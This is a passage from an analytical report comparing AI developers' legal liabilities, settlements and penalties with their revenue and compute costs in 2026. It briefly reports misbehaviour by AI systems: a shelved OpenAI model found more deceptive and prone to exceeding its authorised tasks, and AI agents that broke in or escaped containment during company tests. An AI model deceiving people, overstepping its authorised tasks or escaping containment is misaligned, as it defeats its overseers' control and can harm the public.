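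No court has decided how much, if anything, OpenAI owes. Similar litigation against Meta over social media offers a rough guide. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that states won $942 million from Meta with the same legal approach, and that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before the eight states sued OpenAI. Those states have about 24 million people, or 7% of the American population. If $18 billion were a fair settlement for the whole country, their share by population would be about $1.3 billion.

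That figure could be much too high. The states suing OpenAI have to prove their own allegations, and there are fewer of them than the 42 attorneys general who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, so OpenAI is under less pressure to settle. The figure could also be too low if more states sue. The states' claims would partly concern development, because they are about how OpenAI shaped the model's personality. A court order to make ChatGPT less agreeable could require more training.

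Other old laws apply to what models produce. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google in Ontario because its AI summary falsely described him as a sex offender. Schneier calculated that Google's summaries could contain 16,000 errors a second, based on five trillion searches a year and a 10% error rate. That estimate is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but even a tiny fraction of that number would leave Google with many possible claimants.

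### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a company whose users chat with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It is the best available example of lawsuits helping to bankrupt an AI company. It told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had helped keep it from generating enough cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* also reported that its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties.

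The accounts point to computing costs as the larger problem. Using figures that the news site 404 Media took from Adams's court declaration, Bot Mutiny reported that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. It spent another $19.7 million, or about $2.5 million a month, on staff. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even if it had never hired a lawyer and had earned that much every month, it would have lost:

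$7.0 million + $2.5 million − $5.3 million = $4.2 million a month

Lawsuits may still have reduced the company's chances of survival. Many employees left because they doubted it would last, and investors may have been reluctant to invest new money that could go to plaintiffs. In early 2026 the company settled five cases, including one brought by Megan Garcia, the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The amounts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with the computing bill.

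New legislation played little part in this. Garcia sued in 2024, before California passed SB 243. Character.AI was also probably no longer a frontier developer, since it had stopped developing its own foundation models and begun adapting open-weight ones to save money. Its bankruptcy does illustrate the problem of companies that cannot pay. It reported between $50 million and $100 million in assets, which other creditors will also claim, so a family that has not yet settled may win its case and collect only part of the award.

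### The risks in Anthropic's securities filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business. Anthropic published its *S-1*, the registration document for its listing, on 26 October 2026. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors an incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust.

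Developers would face this exposure without any new statute, because victims of a carelessly released model could already sue for negligence in 2022. SB 53 would add only its penalties, and insuring those would not require a government backstop.

The warning is weak evidence of cost because a risk factor describes what might happen, rather than money the company has spent or set aside. Nearly a third of the 335-page document describes risks, but companies going public commonly publish long lists of them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything.

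The statement about insurance is more informative than most because it is consistent with what insurers have done. OpenAI reportedly obtained at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Semafor reported in October 2025 that Anthropic would pay part of its settlement with authors from its own funds.

### The sums beside revenue and computing costs

Anthropic's figures are the most useful for comparison because its filing made them public. The company reported $16.3 billion in revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026. The loss is misleading because most of it came from revaluing notes issued to investors as Anthropic's stock rose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains this and puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion. It also reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion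 in commitments for computing power.

Spread over the quarter's 92 days, that revenue comes to about $183 million a day.

The cost of a single training run is harder to find, but the price of computing power gives an idea of it. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI's owner, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, which is roughly $3,850 per chip. Suppose a training run used 100,000 of those chips for three months:

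100,000 × $3,850 × 3 = about $1.15 billion

| Sum | Time Anthropic took to earn it, third quarter of 2026 | Share of the $1.15 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation | 8 minutes | 0.09% |
| $3 million, maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | 24 minutes | 0.3% |
| $1.3 billion, the eight states' share of a settlement like Meta's | 7 days | 113% |
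| $1.5 billion, the authors' settlement | 8 days | 130% |
| $3.18 billion, the music publishers' maximum | 17 days | 277% |
| $18 billion, Meta's settlement | 99 days | 1,565% |

Only the first two sums come from new AI laws, and they are too small to influence a training decision. A company would have to break SB 53 more than a thousand times to owe the cost of one such training run. The sums from older law equal or exceed that cost, though they look small next to total spending. For Anthropic, $1.5 billion is 3% of the $50 billion it has committed to data centres in Texas and New York, and about 0.2% of its total computing commitments.

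The settlement was a heavier burden when Anthropic agreed to it. When a judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025, the company's revenue was running at a little over $5 billion a year, and it had just raised $13 billion. The settlement equalled almost 30% of that annual revenue and more than a tenth of the money raised. Eight months later Anthropic raised another $65 billion at more than five times the earlier valuation, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had not deterred its investors. A slower-growing company might have had to cancel a training run to pay the same settlement.

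OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have different finances, and these comparisons might look worse for a company that earns less per dollar of computing. But the SB 53 penalty for one violation would still be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law treats as large, since all of them have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Whether the bills had effects without passing

Even before a bill becomes law, a developer that expects to be liable under it might test more carefully, delay a release or decide not to publish a model's weights. If any developers did this, the bills cost them more than the payments above.

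The main developers published safety frameworks before any state required them, while legislators were proposing liability bills. The bills may have encouraged this, but the companies also had other reasons, including promises to the White House, the EU's code of practice and their own staff's fear of catastrophe. Anthropic states in its policy that it remains free to pause developing its systems. That statement is difficult to attribute to a particular bill.

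Delays in releasing models would be stronger evidence, because they cost money. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nothing public indicates that a liability bill influenced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

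OpenAI's lawyers may still have thought about lawsuits, since the company was facing dozens and a senator was planning a bill on reckless AI agents that month. SB 53 could also have penalised OpenAI if releasing the model had broken its published framework. But that penalty was much less than a popular model can earn in a day, so a company willing to break its own standards for money would have released the model.

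Anthropic described its policy in similar terms, telling investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations or monitoring showed that more testing was needed, EconoTimes reported. It said this could hurt its competitive position. It presented liability as a possible consequence of an accident, not as its reason for holding a model back.

A separate legally imposed delay came from export controls, not liability law. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order had a visible effect within hours, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The revenue it lost is unknown. Its second-quarter revenue was about $127 million a day, based on the growth rate Mowshowitz reported. If the two models would have brought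 in even 5% of that, the 18 days cost Anthropic about $115 million.

Companies have changed their products more often than they have delayed models. After families sued, Character.AI added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Egypt Independent reported that the changes came "in the wake of the lawsuits". The ban for minors came in October 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots. US senators had also been investigating the company. The pending bills may have contributed, but the lawsuits had been running for a year and are the simpler explanation.

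OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger safeguards, in August 2026, two months after Florida sued the company. OpenAI says it is focused on product safety. SB 243 already required some companion chatbot operators to remind minors to take breaks, and OpenAI offers break reminders too. New law may therefore have affected ChatGPT's design. But break reminders cost a developer very little and don't affect how large a model it trains.

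Insurers' decisions give slightly more support to the theory. Lawyers were warning insurers in 2026 that pending state bills could increase claims, and a cautious insurer might have raised its prices in response. But insurers and brokers mainly attributed their reluctance to cover AI companies to existing lawsuits, scarce data and the danger that one fault would harm thousands of clients. Semafor compared the situation to the early market for cyber insurance, where large losses from paid claims led insurers to raise premiums and narrow their cover.

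Lobbying shows that companies took the bills seriously. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later supported the Illinois liability shield, which it would have had little reason to want if it considered liability for catastrophes unimportant. But how much companies spent on this lobbying is unknown. American lobbying reports give a total for a period and list the bills a company worked on, but they do not divide the money among bills. Even complete records would not show how much of OpenAI's spending went on liability and how much on chips, energy or copyright.

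### Deterrence by threat alone

Supporters of liability can reply that when deterrence works, developers who fear liability take precautions, so nobody gets hurt and nobody pays. On this view, the absence of penalties under SB 53 would be a sign of success.

This argument is fair for laws in force, but a bill that might never pass deters less than a law does. In the earlier example, the developer that skipped a three-week test could expect to pay at most $14 million under SB 1047, far less than it stood to gain. If the developer saw a 50% chance that Newsom would veto the pending bill, the expected cost fell to at most $7 million. It was lower still because the penalties would not have applied until 2026.

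A pending bill could matter more for decisions a company cannot reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights in 2025 cannot recall every copy if Congress passes a strict law in 2027. The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, so a cautious developer might reasonably have kept its weights private. It would also have had other reasons, such as protecting its revenue, and an outsider cannot tell which reason was decisive.

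After the veto of SB 1047 in 2024 and the withdrawal of the AILD in 2025, no prominent developer publicly released a model that it said it had been holding back because of either proposal. This is hard to reconcile with a large effect, since developers restrained by the threat of liability should have relaxed when it disappeared. But the evidence is weak, because a company would rarely admit to holding back a model for this reason, and new bills soon replaced the old ones.

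The best evidence of how the laws affected developers would be the legal advice they received before major releases, but American law normally keeps such advice confidential, even in court. Researchers also cannot observe private settlements or models that a company decided not to train. The public record is therefore much stronger evidence against large payments under the new laws than against unannounced caution.

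### What existing law had already achieved

Critics of new legislation can argue that existing law already held developers accountable. The payments give this argument some support. Copyright claims cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and Character.AI made real changes after injury suits. State attorneys general sued OpenAI without waiting for a new statute. The Trump administration took a similar view when it said that existing liability would make developers careful.

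Existing law has worked best, however, where plaintiffs can count the violations, identify the company responsible and show what it did. Cases about pirated books and saved conversations meet those conditions, but a case about a model that helped a stranger attack a hospital may not. According to an analysis for LawAI, a legal research institute, common-law liability makes "a valiant attempt" to give frontier companies enough reason to take care, but falls short.

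The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 also count against the claim that existing law was enough. Several companies failed to contain agents during tests even though they could already be liable for negligence. One failure would prove little, since no legal rule prevents every accident. But negligence law gives weak protection against purely financial loss, so the companies had less reason to prevent such losses than to keep pirated books out of their training data.

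Neither side can cite payments as evidence about catastrophes. No court has yet decided whether a frontier developer must pay for one, and the largest sums in this section concerned books, songs and conversations with chatbots.
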